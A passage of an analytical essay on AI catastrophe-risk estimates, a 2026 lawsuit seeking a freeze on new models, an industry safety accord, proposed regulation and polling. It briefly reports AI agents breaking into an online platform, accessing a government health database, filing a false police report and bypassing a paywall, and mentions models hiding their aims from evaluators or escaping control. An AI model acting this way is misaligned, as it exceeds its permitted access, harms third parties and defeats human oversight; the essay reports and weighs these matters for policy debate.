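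Likelihood is much harder to prove. Amodei's answer on stage is excellent evidence that he believed there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", but using it against him in a lawsuit doesn't make it a measurement. The rules of evidence let a plaintiff offer an opposing party's own words as proof that they are true, but a judge still has to decide how much weight they deserve. When plaintiffs ask a judge to forbid something before it does its worst damage, the judge will usually want evidence that the damage is probable and fairly close, and Amodei specified neither a period nor a model.

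Hubinger's post gives a time period, but the plaintiffs could have trouble using it to prove the risk. California's hearsay exception for a company's own statements generally covers only people with authority to speak for the company on the subject. Federal courts also accept an employee's statement about matters within the employee's job. Because Hubinger wrote "I personally think", a California state court might exclude his 10% for that purpose. The plaintiffs could still use the post to argue that senior people at Anthropic were aware of the danger.

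His admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence would be more useful to the plaintiffs than his stated probability of catastrophe. They make a similar allegation, that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm.

The plaintiffs also have evidence about particular systems. Their first paragraph describes the July break-in at an online platform by hundreds of OpenAI's agents, then lists other incidents from 2026. AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. A court can examine the logs of such incidents and ask which model was responsible, but the harm in most of them was fairly small. The plaintiffs' evidence of extinction is much weaker than their evidence of modest harm,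 and a freeze on all new models is hard to justify without connecting that harm to extinction.

The plaintiffs sometimes present the leaders' statements as more consistent than they are. They write that the defendants put "intolerably high odds" on extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. Musk has given odds of annihilation, but Amodei's phrase doesn't mention extinction, and the statements they quote from Altman and Mark Zuckerberg contain no odds. They follow Amodei's 25% with the sentence "This threat, according to Amodei, includes the potential for a large-scale biological attack". They cite an article about his answer in September 2025 and a report on a Senate hearing in July 2023. The plaintiffs have therefore joined two statements made more than two years apart, though Amodei may well have had biological attacks in mind on stage.

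The plaintiffs quote an even older remark by Altman, who said in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". He added that there would be great companies in the meantime, and the remark sounds at least half like a joke. The plaintiffs also quote the sentence that Blumenthal read out in 2023. Both quotations help to show that Altman had thought about the danger for a long time.

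By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. They could argue that their leaders were giving opinions about a whole industry, that a California order would not bind Chinese developers, and that a legislature should make a decision of this size. Anthropic could add that Hubinger judged the risk from current models to be low. The plaintiffs' best reply would be that they want to stop future models, which by the companies' own account nobody knows how to control.

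Whoever wins, lawyers will probably advise companies to say less. California law already deals with a similar problem. If someone falls on a broken staircase and the owner then repairs it, the victim can't use the repair to prove negligence, because allowing that would discourage repairs. Public warnings have no equivalent protection. A legislature that wanted frank estimates from AI companies could add such protection, for example by limiting how plaintiffs may use the risk reports that companies file with a regulator.

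### Charges of bad faith

Some opponents argue that leaders who give such figures and keep building must be dishonest or reckless. The leaders usually reply that others would build the same systems anyway. The plaintiffs in the November suit reject this defence. In a passage Swenson quotes, they object to companies treating the development of unsafe products "as inevitable", which they say no other industry is allowed to do.

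Nine days after Amodei called for pacing, an antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). By mid-November, the same companies also faced a suit for failing to stop.

The claims in the two suits could both be true, since companies could conspire to slow down a little and still be going dangerously fast. But the suits show how little a warning reveals about motive. Leaders who warn of catastrophe look reckless if they carry on and look like a cartel if they call for everyone to slow down. Better evidence would be what each company did when it had a specific warning and could have acted on it.

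Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, it is far stronger evidence of recklessness than any p(doom), because the executives knew of a particular problem and had a way to reduce it. No theory about rival companies explains why they would ignore it, although they may have had other reasons.

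The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also accuses OpenAI of acting "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT", but its complaint concerns harm to users, including suicides and addiction among minors. To prove that charge, Florida would need evidence of what OpenAI knew about those users. A forecast of human extinction, even from Altman, wouldn't show that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was harming them.

### The rules the leaders prefer

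At the 2023 hearing, Altman proposed that a new government agency license the most capable AI models. Lab leaders have continued to combine warnings with proposals, and critics still suspect them of using the warnings to win support for the proposals.

The companies first got a pact much milder than a licence. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding" and compared to a constitution. The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers only vaguely to future laws. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

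Nvidia signed even though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismisses talk of extinction. He sat beside Trump and agreed to the same controls as Amodei. He explained, "Safety is how trust is earned." People with very different estimates of the risk can therefore support outside evaluation, at least when it is voluntary. Views of what the accord achieved also differed. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

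In November, Amodei published an outline of a law that would go further. It would require outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the pace of development, and let the government block risky training. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal doesn't depend on the 25% estimate he had given a year earlier, because he intends the rules to lower the risk whatever its size.

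Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests. The charge is plausible, because Anthropic is among the leading companies and would help write the rules for those behind it. But a rule isn't bad just because a company benefits from it. A law against unsafe aircraft, for example, would benefit both a careful airline and its passengers.

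Whether the waiting period would protect Anthropic depends on which companies it covers. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival and the rule requires a three-month wait before the next model. If the rule applies to both companies, the lead stays at six months. If it applies only above a level of capability that the rival hasn't reached, the rival continues while Anthropic waits, and the lead shrinks to three months. A legislator worried about regulatory capture could choose the second version, though it would do less to slow the field.

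Sacks had also welcomed an accord that calls for outside evaluators, so his disagreement with Amodei may be more about whether a law should require them than about the evaluators themselves. Compulsory rules are harder to escape, but also harder to change if they are badly designed. Showing that the risk is 10% or 25% would not settle whether to require evaluators by law.

### What the public thinks

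Opinion polls show that many people are worried about AI, but not how probable they think a catastrophe is. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, which Our World in Data included in a comparison of surveys, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

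Someone can be very concerned about a 1% chance that everyone dies, so the 73% doesn't mean that most Americans accept Hubinger's figure. People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about something other than extinction. Axios noted that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres before extinction became a common topic. A politician could fairly cite the polls as support for slowing AI down, but not for any particular estimate.

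The polls also can't show whether experts' warnings caused the worry. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, came closer to answering that in experiments published in 2025. They showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the theory that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms.

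It doesn't show what a percentage adds to a warning. To find out, researchers could give everyone the same warning from the same expert, but include "more than 10%" in only half of the copies. They could then ask readers about specific policies as well as fear, since a number might frighten them more without changing what they want the government to do.

### Which measures need the number to be right

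Supporters of a long ban on superintelligence have the greatest need for an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, if they justify the ban by the number of deaths it would prevent. The earlier estimate was that if AI could immediately halve the world's death rate, each year of delay would lead to about 30 million additional deaths. A 20-year ban would then lead to 600 million, or about 7% of the number of people alive today. To save lives on balance, the ban would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 7 percentage points.

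Someone who puts the risk at 25% without a ban and 10% with one should support the ban, because it would cut the risk by 15 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 5% without a ban should oppose it on these grounds, even if it would eliminate the risk. The threshold is high only because of the expected cures, so someone who doubts that AI would save many lives could support the same ban at a much lower risk.

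Outside testing is far easier to justify. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at about $13 million, so if testing cost $5 billion a year, it would have to prevent about 385 deaths a year on average to be worth the money. Even if it prevented nothing except extinction, it would only need to lower the yearly risk by about 1 in 21 million. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 is roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, so even by their estimate, removing a thousandth of the risk would be enough. Testing would also catch some of the faults that lead to ordinary break-ins.

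| Measure | What has to be true for it to be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents | AI systems sometimes do harm that others can learn from |
| Outside testing and embedded evaluators | Evaluators find some serious faults in time to fix them |
| Power to block a model | Tests can tell dangerous models from safe ones |
| Speed limits and pacing | The risk is more than negligible, and extra time lowers it |
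| A long ban, justified by expected deaths | The risk without the ban is high, and the ban would remove much of it |

The case for incident reporting doesn't depend on a p(doom). The Australian government would want to know that an AI agent had entered its health database even if extinction were impossible. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Amodei welcomed a hotline that the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents, which the two governments can use even if they disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone.

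Supporters of a ban can object that these measures are popular because they require so little. If a superintelligence could escape human control the first time anyone built one, a report on the incident would arrive too late. They can also argue, for example, that the people at risk haven't consented. That argument requires the risk to exceed some tolerable limit, but it doesn't require an exact figure. Hubinger's estimate is well above the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year that Britain applies to hazardous industries, while the superforecasters' is below it, so anyone making the argument still needs some idea of which estimate is closer to the truth.

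Congress could decide now, without waiting for that answer, what evidence would trigger a stop. For example, it could bar companies from using a model to build its successor if evaluators find that the model hides its aims from them. Lawmakers who think the risk is 1% could vote for this alongside those who think it is 25%, because anyone who expects the tests to find nothing would also expect the rule to have little effect.
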